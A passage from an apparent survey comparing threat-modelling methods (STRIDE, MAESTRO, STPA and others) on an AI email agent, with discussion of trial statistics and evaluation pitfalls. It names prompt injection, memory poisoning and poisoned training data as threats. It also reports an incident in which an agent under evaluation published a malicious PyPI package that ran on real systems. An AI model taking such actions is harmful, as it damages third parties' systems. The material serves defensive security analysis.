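An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses, for example by signing an email as Maria and asking the agent to update her address. STPA-Sec, the security variant that Young and Leveson described in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), adds such deliberate causes to the analysis. The rest of the reasoning stays the same, and so does much of the solution. Requiring the user to confirm the full address before the agent can send an attachment helps whether the model makes a mistake or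 an attacker deceives it.

The analyst can also use STPA to find two threats that most of the earlier methods missed. The first is a wrong report that the user believes. In STPA, the user is a controller who acts on the agent's reports, so the analyst has to consider what happens in this case. The second is a safeguard that occasionally fails, which in STPA is a needed control action that doesn't happen. STPA doesn't measure how often the safeguard fails, so the analyst still has to test it.

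Recent incidents make this approach more relevant. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a Claude Mythos 5 agent published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, during an evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. According to Anthropic, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An attack tree would need an outside attacker at the root, and this incident had none. In STPA's terms, the action "publish a package" was unsafe because the library was real, and one cause was that the controller, here the agent, was acting on false information about its surroundings.

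Mylius applied STPA to advanced AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). The analysis started from a published safety argument for a company that uses an AI agent internally and monitors it in case it tries to cause harm. Mylius derived a list of unsafe control actions, traced the causes of some of them, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This conclusion is plausible, but the study didn't compare analysts who used STPA with analysts who didn't.

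STPA has weaknesses too. Someone who copies mail from an unencrypted connection doesn't change any control action, so STRIDE's information disclosure prompt is a more direct way to find eavesdropping. STPA also doesn't include information about AI attacks, so an analyst unfamiliar with them would do better to use a catalogue alongside it. Otherwise, an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection may list "the model misunderstands the message" as a cause without realising that a stranger can make this happen deliberately.

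### The methods side by side

The table leaves out ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, which are catalogues rather than methods. The entries for effort are estimates for the email agent.

| Method | Starting point | What the diagram must show | Knowledge supplied | Main blind spots | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Each element or flow | Elements, flows, trust boundaries | Six categories, threat trees from 2006 | AI attacks, accidents, long chains | Moderate: 61 cells |
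| Attack trees | An attacker's goal | No diagram required | None | Goals nobody lists, accidents | Moderate to high: one tree per goal |
| ATAG | Facts about the agents | Agents, connections, models | Rules and known weaknesses | Attacks without a rule | High at first, then automatic |
| Mauri and Damiani | Assets over the model's life | Assets from every stage | Typical failures and known attacks | Live prompts, agent memory | High: several questions per asset |
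| ASTRIDE | A picture of the system | Elements and flows | Four attacks on agents | Anything not drawn, most accidents | Low, plus checking the output |
| STRIDE-AI of 2026 | Trust boundaries | Flows, unreliable controls | AI meanings for the six categories, checklists | Conventional threats, accidents | Moderate: six categories per boundary, plus trees |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers | Which parts belong to each layer | About 50 threats | Accidents, variation between runs | 30 minutes for a minimum, much more for a full review |
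| OWASP's list with its six questions | What the agent can do | No diagram required | 17 threats with examples and fixes | Ordinary mistakes, general software threats | Low: 14 threats |
| STPA and STPA-Sec | Losses and unsafe actions | Controllers, actions, feedback | Four ways an action can be unsafe | Eavesdropping, unfamiliar AI attacks | High: four questions per action, then causes |

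## What trials with human analysts have measured, and why they rarely pick a winner

The strengths and blind spots described so far come mostly from reasoning about one email agent. In a trial, researchers randomly assign analysts to different methods, give them all the same system to analyse, and score the threats they report. *Precision* is the share of reported threats that the researchers judge valid. *Coverage*, which most papers call recall, is the share of a reference list of threats that the analysts found. *Productivity* is the number of valid threats found per hour.

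Several research groups have run trials with human analysts, mostly students. The results give a fair idea of how much a team using STRIDE will miss, but little reason to choose one method over another.

### How much a STRIDE team finds

Over three years, Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 master's students applying STRIDE in a university course. The main results come from the first two years, when 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. All the teams used STRIDE per element with threat trees, so the study describes STRIDE but doesn't compare it with another method.

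On average, a team found 21.1 valid threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 invalid ones. Average precision was 0.81 and average coverage 0.36. The teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their precision (0.76) and coverage (0.31) were slightly lower.

The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder found more of them. There was no clear link between the hours a team spent and the number of valid threats it found. A team's feeling that it has been thorough is therefore weak evidence that it has.

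Coverage also varied widely between teams, from 13% (8 valid threats found, 52 missed) to 96% (53 found, 2 missed). The students had similar backgrounds, the same lectures and the same method, although the teams chose which part of the system to analyse. With this much variation, a difference between two methods would have to be very large to stand out.

### Two ways of applying STRIDE

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with 110 students. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element and 13 used STRIDE per interaction to analyse a home monitoring system in a four-hour lab. Mbaka and Tuma repeated the comparison with 45 students, who worked mostly in pairs and had about two hours. The table also includes the study by Scandariato and colleagues.

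| Study | STRIDE variant | Teams | Valid threats per hour | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | Per element | 10 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per element | 14 | 4.35 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Per interaction | 13 | 3.27 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per element | 12 | 2.5 | 0.40 | No data |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Per interaction | 10 | 3.57 | 0.43 | No data |

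The only significant overall difference between the variants was in coverage, which was better with per element in the 2018 trial (p = 0.028). If the variants were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in 100. But Tuma and Scandariato tested three outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely, and the result misses the 0.017 threshold that a common correction for this would set. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure coverage, so their trial could not confirm the result.

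On the two outcomes that both trials measured, STRIDE per element was slightly ahead in 2018 and STRIDE per interaction was slightly ahead in 2022. One pair of students accounts for much of the 2022 lead in productivity. They reported 10 valid threats and 30 invalid ones in 55 minutes. Without them, the per-interaction average falls from 3.57 to 2.8 valid threats an hour, close to the per-element average of 2.5.

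Precision varied much more between studies than between variants. For STRIDE per element it was 0.81, 0.62 and 0.40 in the three studies, whereas the variants never differed by more than 0.04 within a trial. The two trials used the same home monitoring system, but the teams, the time allowed and the scoring all differed. A difference between one paper's precision for method A and another paper's precision for method B therefore probably reflects the experiments more than the methods.

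### Attack trees, diagrams and cards

Opdahl and Sindre (2009) compared attack trees with *misuse cases*, in which analysts describe how someone could abuse each of the system's functions. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the study's 63 students tended to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct or relevant. Karpati and colleagues (2014) compared the same two methods in an industrial setting. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports that attack trees again produced more threats in that study, but the difference was not significant.

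Together, these two trials are mild evidence that analysts list more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. Neither trial included STRIDE, so they don't help someone choose between STRIDE and attack trees.

Labunets and colleagues compared a visual risk assessment method, CORAS, with a textual one, SREP. In their first experiment, participants identified threats more effectively with the visual method. In a replication, the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and security controls (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022, *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*). A team that read only the first experiment would have had a reasonable but probably mistaken case for switching to diagrams.

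Mead, Shull and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, compared STRIDE with two less structured methods, using an aircraft maintenance system and a swarm of drones. The first, *Security Cards*, is a deck for brainstorming about attackers and their aims. In the second, *persona non grata*, analysts imagine particular people who would misuse the system.

Teams with Security Cards found almost all the types of threat but also reported many false ones. STRIDE teams reported few false threats, but their results were inconsistent and seemed to depend more on who was in the team. With persona non grata, teams reported fewer false threats and agreed more with one another. The best choice therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss a threat or to spend time on a false one. A team with an expert who can quickly discard bad suggestions might reasonably prefer the cards.

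### Trials with professionals

The 2019 study *Finding Security Threats That Matter* compared STRIDE with its risk-first version, eSTRIDE. Seven car industry professionals, split into two teams, analysed an app for updating a vehicle's control software. The STRIDE team found 12 valid threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but the eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats while the STRIDE team found four.

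The 2021 version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter* added a second company and reported the same pattern. The methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but eSTRIDE users found twice as many high-priority ones. This is plausible, since eSTRIDE is designed to find them. However, Tuma and colleagues had only 15 participants in four teams. In the 2019 comparison, the eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, and the STRIDE team finished about an hour early. Tuma and colleagues accept that differences in how the teams worked may have come from team dynamics.

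The two teams in 2019 found 12 and 13 valid threats, with only six in common, so together they found 19. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same calculation here gives 12 × 13 / 6 = 26 threats in total, including seven that neither team found. This assumes that the teams searched independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. Some are surely harder, so the real total could well be higher. For an important system, it is probably worth asking a second team to look for threats, whichever method it uses.

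### Trials on AI systems

No published trial appears to have given analysts different threat-modelling methods for the same AI system and scored their findings. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature in June 2025 and selected eight papers on threat modelling for AI. Six evaluated their method with a case study, one with a proof of concept and one with a usability study.

In their own comparison of three AI-specific methods, the researchers applied the methods themselves, so it isn't a trial of analysts either. Seven developers at the company, who hadn't used any of the three, then read a report and rated each method. They gave ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, the highest ratings on every measure, including effort. Scandariato's students had used STRIDE for days and still misjudged how complete their work was, so ratings from people who have only read a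 report are weak evidence of how well a method works.

In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), the study that introduced ThreatFinderAI, seven participants used the tool on an AI healthcare platform, and the researchers compared the results with a threat model made by experts. No group used another method, so the study can't show whether STRIDE would have done as well.

In their 2024 pilot, Mbaka and Tuma studied AI as an assistant. They showed 41 students ten real and ten bogus threats to two ordinary software systems and asked which were real. Some students could ask ChatGPT-3.5 for advice, and some had a data flow diagram.

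| Material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with AI advice accepted more threats of both kinds, and all of them took the model's first answer. Current models are far better than ChatGPT-3.5, so these error rates are outdated, but people may still accept the first answer. The pilot also tested whether students could recognise a valid threat, which is easier than thinking of one, so it is weak evidence of how well a method elicits threats.

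### "No significant difference" does not mean "the same"

When researchers find no significant difference between two methods, the methods may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. An *equivalence test* can provide positive evidence that two methods perform about equally well.

The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out method A being better by more than the margin, and the other does the same for method B. If both tests succeed, the methods are equivalent within that margin. If either fails, the result is inconclusive, because the methods may differ by more than the margin or the trial may have been too imprecise to show that they don't.

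In their 2022 trial, Mbaka and Tuma tested whether the variants were equivalent, using margins of 0.05 for precision and 0.5 valid threats an hour for productivity. The p-values were 0.40 and 0.72, far above the 0.05 threshold for showing equivalence. Mbaka and Tuma concluded that the variants were "not equivalent", but the trial also found no significant difference between them, so it showed neither that they differ nor that they are equivalent.

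The 90% confidence interval for the difference in precision, calculated from the individual team results, runs from 0.18 in favour of per element to 0.22 in favour of per interaction. To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to lie within 0.05 of zero. With 22 teams that varied this much, the interval would have extended about 0.20 in each direction even if the two averages had been identical, so the test could not have shown equivalence.

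### How many teams a trial needs

Researchers can estimate the number of teams they need before they start. For a comparison of two averages, the usual approximation for the number of teams per method is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here, *d* is the true gap between the methods, and *s* is the standard deviation of the teams' scores, a measure of how widely they vary. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists.

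In the 2022 trial, the standard deviation of precision was about 0.27. To detect a difference of 0.05 between two methods, researchers would need about 460 teams for each method (2 × 7.84 × 0.0729 / 0.0025).

| True gap in precision | Teams per method | Students in total, working in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 460 | 1,840 |
| 0.10 | 115 | 460 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 116 |
| 0.33 | 11 | 44 |

The last row has roughly the same sample size as the 2022 trial. That trial could reliably have detected only a very large difference, such as precision of 0.40 against 0.73. It had about a 7% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05. Showing that two methods are equivalent within a margin of 0.05 would take about 500 teams per method for an 80% chance of success, even if the methods were identical.

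A trial would need fewer teams if their results were more consistent. Precision varied much less in the study by Scandariato and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and at that level about 76 teams per method would be enough to detect a gap of 0.05. But coverage in the same study had a standard deviation of 0.25, so detecting the same gap would take about 390 teams per method. Coverage is usually the more important measure, because a team can discard an invalid threat but can't fix one it never found.

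Every team could instead use both methods, each on a different system, so that researchers compare each team with itself. If a team's two precision scores had a correlation of 0.5, about 230 teams in total would be enough to detect a gap of 0.05, compared with 920 in the ordinary design. But people remember what they learned from the first method. An analyst who reads about prompt injection in OWASP's list will still know about it when she moves on to STRIDE. Starting half the teams with each method would not remove this effect.

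### Problems that more teams would not solve

Even a trial with 1,840 students could give a misleading answer, partly because it would test the training and instructions along with the method. In the 2018 trial, the per-interaction teams had more complicated documentation and less extensive examples of threats than the per-element teams. Tuma and Scandariato suggest that this may explain the gap in coverage. Their other possible explanation, that the per-interaction teams drew larger diagrams, seems less likely because both groups had an average of about 23 threats to find. If the documentation was responsible, better examples might remove the gap without any change to the method.

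The amount of training matters too. Scandariato's students had three lectures of two and a half hours each, whereas most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours of training in threat modelling. A short course may favour a method that is easy to learn over one that works better after months of practice.

The reference list can also favour one method. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) reports that evaluators usually compare a threat model with one made by an expert or another person. The paper uses systems with known flaws instead. In Scandariato's study, two of the experimenters decided which entries in the STRIDE threat trees applied to the system, and counted a threat as valid only if it clearly matched one of those entries.

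That was a sensible way to measure how thoroughly students applied STRIDE, but it would be a poor way to compare STRIDE with an AI-specific method. The trees have no branch for prompt injection, so an analyst who found it in the email agent might lose marks. A reference list taken from OWASP would instead favour a method that gives analysts the same list.

Even with a fair list, experimenters have to decide how to count vague answers. The STRIDE team in the 2019 industrial study documented 27 threats, but 15 of them had neither a realistic attack scenario nor a specific vulnerability. Tuma and colleagues set these aside for insufficient information, which left 12 valid threats, no invalid ones and a precision of 1.00. Counting the 15 as invalid would have lowered precision to 0.44. In the 2022 student trial, Mbaka and Tuma counted threats without a description or stated assumptions as invalid,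 and average precision was about 0.4. The professionals may well have been better than the students, but we can't tell from these precision figures because the two studies treated vague threats differently.

Most of the trials also used only one system. Adding teams to a trial on a home monitoring system gives a more precise result for that system, but doesn't show which method works better for an email agent. If one method happens to suit systems with many sensors, a larger trial on such a system will only make its advantage there look more certain. To draw a general conclusion, researchers need to repeat the comparison on several different systems.

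Testing a method on students is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. Scandariato and colleagues cite studies in which students did about as well as professionals at tasks such as selecting requirements. But AI-specific methods help partly by supplying knowledge, so a student who has never heard of memory poisoning might gain a lot from MAESTRO's lists, while a specialist in AI security might gain almost nothing. An average measured on students, even if accurate for them, could therefore be wrong for a company that wants to use the method.

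Finally, these trials count the threats that analysts list but don't measure whether listing them prevents attacks. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large organisations. Teams mostly followed up on the results ad hoc, and later security tests tended to find problems that the teams had not fixed. A method that produces a longer list won't make a system safer if nobody acts on it.

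Threat modelling can also have benefits that a count of threats doesn't measure. The Dutch practitioners valued it for making developers more aware of security. Scandariato and colleagues saw something similar in their third year. Before using STRIDE, the teams assumed the system would somehow check who its users were. Afterwards, they wrote specific requirements for protecting passwords, ending idle sessions and watching for suspicious logins. There was no comparison group, so a second look at the system without STRIDE might have had the same effect.

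Measuring prevented attacks directly would require another very large trial. Suppose one agent in ten suffers a serious attack each year, and a better method would halve that risk. Researchers would need to follow about 430 agents per method for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many of those agents would probably switch to a new model before the year ended.

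## What scenario analyses can and cannot show about a method

Since trials rarely settle which method is better, much of the case for AI-specific methods rests on *scenario analysis*. A scenario analysis, such as the work on the email agent, reasons through a described system or attack without measuring how analysts perform or what happens to the system afterwards. *A Process for Reviewing Design Science Research Papers to Enhance Content Knowledge* (2024) lists the illustrative scenario as a separate type of evaluation from experiments and case studies, but the labels in papers can blur this distinction. Mauri and Damiani's "case study" of solar plants was close to a scenario, because they applied the method themselves and did not measure how anyone else fared with it.

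### Five claims about a method

"This method works" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method can express a threat | A known attack and a category that fits it |
| One of its steps elicits the threat | The written procedure, followed on a described system without relying on knowledge of the answer |
| It elicits more than a rival over a stated set of threats | Both methods, applied with equal care to a set that somebody fixed beforehand |
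| Analysts using it find more | A trial with random assignment and enough teams |
| Teams using it build safer systems | Incident rates over a stated period, for comparable systems |

The easiest claim to support is that a method can describe a threat, followed by the claim that it prompts analysts to consider the threat, and then the claim that they will do so in practice. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the next. STRIDE's categories can describe prompt injection without leading an analyst to think of it. Even if a method includes a step that elicits a threat, a tired analyst filling in her fiftieth table cell may rush through that step.

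A claim that is harder to establish can be true even when an easier one is false. For example, a team that used a poor method might still build a safer agent, simply because the review made its developers more careful.

*The Method Evaluation Model* (Moody, 2003) gives a reason why the last two claims are so much harder to support. Following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, Moody separates "knowledge that", which is true or false, from "knowledge how", which is effective or ineffective. A method is knowledge how, so only success in practice can validate it. Scenarios are still useful for checking claims about the written procedure, such as "STRIDE has a step that directs the analyst to forged email". Anyone can check that claim by reading the procedure and trying it on a diagram, but reading alone can't show that STRIDE helps people.

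### What one scenario can settle

A single scenario can refute a general claim. For example, the claim that STRIDE covers prompt injection, meaning that it elicits the threat, is false if the newcomer from the earlier example can finish all 61 cells and answer every prompt correctly without ever considering prompt injection. The refutation depends on her doing everything the method requires. If she had skipped flow 4, the scenario would only show that she was careless.

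Critics' claim that STRIDE can't find problems specific to agents is equally open to challenge, because STRIDE's repudiation prompt brings up the dispute over whether the user or the agent sent an email.

One scenario can't establish that a method is better in general. On the email agent, MAESTRO leads a newcomer to poisoned training data, which plain STRIDE doesn't. STRIDE leads her to the forged email from a manager, which is easy to miss when using MAESTRO's lists. Each result proves that one method does better on at least one threat, so the choice of threat determines which method looks better.

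A longer list of threats helps less than it seems to. If a method elicits seven of nine threats, its 78% success rate would apply to other systems only if the nine were a fair sample of the threats agents face, and nobody drew them as a sample. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* labels the evidence for a claim "limited" if it comes from one study, or only from evaluation meant to improve a design. The evidence for a claim of superiority based on one scenario is therefore limited at best.

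### How scenarios mislead

**The author chooses the scenario.** People who invent a method usually demonstrate it on a system where it has something to add. A method with a category for memory poisoning will look good on an agent with a memory. This needn't be dishonest, since the problem in the scenario probably inspired the method. Even measured comparisons depend heavily on such choices. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* describes studies of software that detects network intrusions. In one, the random forest algorithm came first with 99.9% accuracy, against 98% for two kinds of neural network. Other careful studies put neural networks first. The paper explains that the studies differed in design by more than enough to produce such gaps. A scenario would be fairer if it used a system published before the new method existed, or if a defender of the old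 method chose half the threats.

The scoring can also favour one side. In *Damaged Merchandise?*, Gray and Salzman (1998) reviewed five influential experiments on methods for finding flaws in user interfaces, and warned that experimenters often classified one method's findings using another method's categories. Sorting STRIDE's output into MAESTRO's seven layers and counting the empty layers as failures repeats this mistake.

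**Hindsight** biases anyone who already knows the attack, usually in favour of the method they are defending. To someone who has read about prompt injection, STRIDE's 1999 example of untrusted data run as code clearly seems to point to it, but a beginner in 2020 would probably have missed the connection. One safeguard is to write out the path to each threat, quoting the method's prompt and stating the fact on the diagram that together lead there. If the path needs a fact that is neither on the diagram nor in the method's materials, the method can express the threat, but the scenario hasn't shown that the method elicits it.

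**Careless use of the old method** is easy to overlook because papers seldom print the full analysis. An author may spend far more time on a new method than on STRIDE. STRIDE will look ineffective on the email agent if the author uses the six category names without the threat trees, draws the agent as a single circle, and skips every flow inside the trust boundary. A reader should ask to see the STRIDE diagram and the answer in each cell. For Zambare and colleagues' network-monitoring agent, there is no such analysis to inspect.

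The result of a scenario analysis also depends on the analyst's skill. Gray and Salzman call participants who are much better or worse than average "Wildcards", and note that one Wildcard can decide the result in a group of three but is less likely to in a group of 10 or 20. A scenario analysis often has a single analyst, who invented one of the methods and knows it better than anyone else, so no statistical test can separate the analyst's skill from the method's quality.

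*Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, a later paper on the same usability research, compares published methods to recipes, which are at best a guide to what people cook. "We applied STRIDE" is therefore a poor description of an analysis, because it omits whether the analyst used the threat trees, who drew the diagram, and what the analyst already knew about language models.

### The fair baseline

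The most common error is probably to mistake extra knowledge for a better procedure. Most AI-specific methods come with a list of AI attacks, which plain STRIDE lacks. If analysts find prompt injection with an AI-specific method but not with plain STRIDE, the list alone may explain the difference. The fair baseline is STRIDE plus the same list.

The analyst works through the usual cells and, at each element, also considers every catalogue entry that could apply there. She collects the entries that match no element, because they may point to something missing from the diagram. For example, an entry for poisoned training data would match nothing on the email agent's diagram, which should prompt her to ask where the model came from.

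Several advantages over plain STRIDE on the email agent look different against this baseline:

| Method | Advantage over plain STRIDE | Against STRIDE plus the same knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRIDE | Elicits prompt injection and the false note in memory | Disappears, because the names of its four threats are enough |
| MAESTRO | Elicits poisoned training data | Disappears, because the threat is on its lists |
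| MAESTRO | Follows an attack across several parts of the system | Remains, because STRIDE has no such step |
| Mauri and Damiani | Elicits the contract sent to the wrong Maria | Remains, because it comes from asking what an email must not do |
| STPA | Elicits the wrong Maria | Remains, because STPA supplies no list of AI attacks |

An evaluator with more time can test both procedures with and without the catalogue. In an invented example with 20 threats, plain STRIDE finds 8 and STRIDE with the catalogue finds 15, while the new procedure finds 10 without the catalogue and 16 with it. Comparing plain STRIDE only with the new procedure plus the catalogue would show the number doubling from 8 to 16. But adding the catalogue to STRIDE would yield seven of those eight extra threats, and switching to the new procedure would then add one more.

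Knowledge and procedure are sometimes hard to tell apart. "Could a stranger's text act as an instruction?" is a catalogue entry phrased as a question. "Who can write text that reaches this element?" is closer to procedure, because it could also lead to an attack that nobody has named yet. One way to check is to rewrite the question as a catalogue entry and give it to a STRIDE analyst. If she then does as well as an analyst using the original question, the question was adding knowledge.

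A team choosing a method has reason to care where the benefit comes from, because it can keep the method it knows and download a list. It will have to update the list as new attacks appear, whichever procedure it uses. MAESTRO's lists are a real improvement over plain STRIDE, and that would be the right comparison if plain STRIDE were the only alternative.

### From scenarios to stronger evidence

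Researchers who evaluate other kinds of method have already worked out where desk analysis is useful. In *DESMET*, Kitchenham, Linkman and Law (1997) identified nine ways to evaluate software engineering methods and wrote detailed guidelines for formal experiments, quantitative case studies and *feature analysis*, in which the evaluator lists the features that matter and judges how well each candidate provides them. *Criteria Based Evaluation Framework for Service Oriented Methodologies* (2020) explains that the form of feature analysis that takes the least effort is *screening*, which a researcher does from the available documents. *X-Driven Methodologies for SOA System Development* (2021) adds that one person does the screening, whereas a qualitative survey draws on a group of people who have used or studied the methods.

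A table of likely results for the email agent is screening in this sense, and it is good enough for a shortlist. *One Size Fits All?* (2026), a study of templates for recording software design decisions, used feature analysis this way. Experts scored five templates, and only the best two went into a controlled experiment with students. The same approach would suit threat modelling, because a trial needs many teams.

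Screening usually ends in a weighted score, which can look more objective than it is. In an invented example, an evaluator gives MAESTRO 4 out of 5 for AI attacks, 1 for accidents and 3 for ease of use, and gives STPA 2, 5 and 2. MAESTRO wins by 16 to 13 if AI attacks count three times as much as each other feature, but STPA wins by 19 to 10 if accidents do. The team should therefore fix the weights before it sees the scores, and base them on the harm it most wants to prevent.

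*FEDS* (Venable, Pries-Heje and Baskerville, 2014) classifies evaluations in two ways. An evaluation is *formative* if it is meant to improve the design and *summative* if it is meant to judge the result. It is *naturalistic* if real people use the real thing on real problems, and *artificial* otherwise. Scenario analysis is artificial and is best used formatively. The email agent scenario showed that STRIDE needs a question about who wrote the text at flow 5, and a team can add that question without waiting for a trial. The same scenario is a weak basis for certifying the improved version.

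Venable and colleagues also distinguish *efficacy*, meaning that the method itself causes the benefit, from *effectiveness*, meaning that the method works in real use. A scenario with a fair baseline is a modest attempt to show efficacy. They recommend testing effectiveness early with real users when the main risk is human. This applies to threat modelling, since a sound procedure can still fail if analysts find it tedious or misread it.

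Real use isn't sufficient evidence either. One of their examples is GIST, a method for designing websites, which its creators tried at a Fortune 50 company. The company reportedly considered the result a huge success, but it was comparing GIST with whatever it had done before, which the GIST paper didn't describe. A company's report that MAESTRO "worked for us" would also leave out what MAESTRO was being compared with.

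Moody's model helps interpret users' opinions, another common kind of evidence. It separates a method's efficacy from people's perceptions of its ease and usefulness, and predicts that these perceptions determine whether they adopt it. The seven developers' ratings of three AI-specific methods are therefore some evidence about which method colleagues might agree to use.

In *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, a reply to Gray and Salzman, Mackay argues for triangulation, which means using several kinds of study to answer a question. If a fair scenario, a small trial and reports from practice all favour the same method, together they support it more strongly than any one of them alone, provided that their weaknesses differ. Three scenarios by the same author would have the same weaknesses.

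### Claims that no evidence could refute

Some claims about methods cannot be settled by any study. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the point that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come.

The claim that an agent is secure *only if* its team used an AI-specific method is hard to refute, because someone would have to show that an agent whose team used only plain STRIDE is secure. Five years without a successful attack wouldn't show that, since an attack could still succeed later. The claim that an AI-specific method is *sufficient* for security is easier to refute, because one successful attack on an agent whose team used the method would be enough.

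Herley explains that setting security goals through threat modelling doesn't remove the problem. A team can check whether its agent meets the goals, and an unforeseen attack can show that they were not enough, but nothing can show that one of them was unnecessary. A formal proof doesn't help either, because proving that a measure is necessary requires assuming what attackers will be able to do.

The milder claim that a method "improves security" has a similar weakness. If agents whose teams used it suffer just as many attacks as other agents, its defenders have three ready answers:

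- The method may matter only in an emergency. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.
- Attackers may have found a cheaper route, such as a stolen login, and may return to the first one later.
- The attack may be too rare to measure. If it affects one user in a million each year, a study would probably need millions of users over several years.

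Any of these answers could be correct, but if they are always available, no result can count against the method. Herley worries that such measures then accumulate, because new attacks can justify adding a measure and nothing can justify removing one. His example is using a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with moderately strong passwords, the user would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. A team that accepts STRIDE, attack trees, MAESTRO and STPA as all "necessary" is likewise accumulating methods, with no basis for deciding which to drop.

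*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues in partial reply that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper said scientific theories do. This is sensible for a claim such as "this design resists prompt injection", but Herley already accepts that one attack can refute such a claim, so the reply doesn't defend claims that a security measure is necessary.

A better reply builds on Herley's own suggestion to state the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. For threat modelling, the condition can be that the system contains a particular weakness, and the outcome can be whether the analyst reports it. Unlike an agent's security, this outcome is observable, because anyone can check whether the analyst has written "a stranger's email could plant a false note in the memory". The claim that nobody can find memory poisoning without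 an AI-specific method is therefore falsifiable, because a single analyst who found it with STRIDE's 1999 wording would refute it.

This makes the first four of the five claims in the table testable. The claim about safer systems also becomes testable if it specifies a population, a period and a difference in incident rates. Herley treats failure to find a significant difference as the closest one can get to showing that two groups are equal. An equivalence test is better in principle, but it would still be extremely expensive to run because attacks are rare.

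The narrower claims don't show that a method makes systems safer. Herley points out that it is easy to prove a longer password more secure if "secure" just means harder to guess, but the proof doesn't show that anyone will suffer fewer break-ins. Defining a good method as one that finds more threats has the same problem. Showing that the method improves safety also requires evidence that the team fixed the problems it found and that the fixes stop attacks.

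### What to judge besides coverage

Even a perfect measure of coverage would leave out much of what a team needs from a method. *ThreMoLIA* reported in 2025 that threat modelling had no agreed benchmark and no established metrics for the quality of its results. Four other criteria are worth checking, and a scenario can help with each.

**Repeatability** is whether two analysts get similar results from the same system. Moody measured something similar in an experiment where 41 students each used one of three methods to divide a large data model into clusters. He measured how far each student's number of clusters was from the group's average. Comparing counts isn't enough for threats, because the two car industry teams from 2019 had almost equal counts but shared less than a third of their distinct threats. One person working through a scenario can't measure repeatability but can spot instructions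 that two people would read differently, such as MAESTRO's uncertain placement of tools.

A method can also be checked without a list of right answers. ThreMoLIA plans to use *metamorphic relationships*, which are rules about how the output should change when the input does. For example, if a team renames the supplier in the email agent, the threats should stay the same. If the team adds a second mailbox with the same connections, the threats to the first should still be there. A method that fails such a check has a problem, regardless of its coverage.

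**Effort** can be partly estimated from the procedure. At five minutes a cell, STRIDE's 61 cells take about five hours. This estimate is rough because the model's six cells will take much longer than most, and it leaves out drawing the diagram and writing up the results. Effort should also include the time the team spends rejecting false threats.

**Traceability** means that a reader can trace each threat back to the element and the prompt that produced it, and can see why the analyst rejected the others. This matters most when the design changes. Suppose the email agent gains a calendar to which strangers can send invitations. That adds one data store and three flows, which give 12 new STRIDE cells that the team can identify exactly. The team should also reopen the model's cells, because invitations are another way for strangers' text to reach the model. With an attack tree, the team has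 to reread every branch, because the calendar might offer a new way to reach any of the goals.

**Usefulness for choosing defences** is arguably the most important of the four, because finding a threat only helps if someone can act on it. An evaluator can ask a developer to name a design change that would address each threat the method finds. Ten threats that the same approval step would address may be less useful than three that need different fixes, even though the longer list would score better on coverage.

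## Comparing methods by their coverage of a threat list

Coverage is only one thing a team needs from a method, but it is the easiest to quantify. A coverage score depends on the reference list and the scoring rules as well as on the method, and changing the list or the rules can reverse a ranking.

### How to score coverage

The evaluator should choose the reference list before running any method, and the list should come from people who used none of the methods under comparison. It must also include the kinds of harm the team cares about. If the list contains only attacks, an STPA analyst gets no credit for finding a harm that involves no attacker, such as a contract sent to the wrong Maria.

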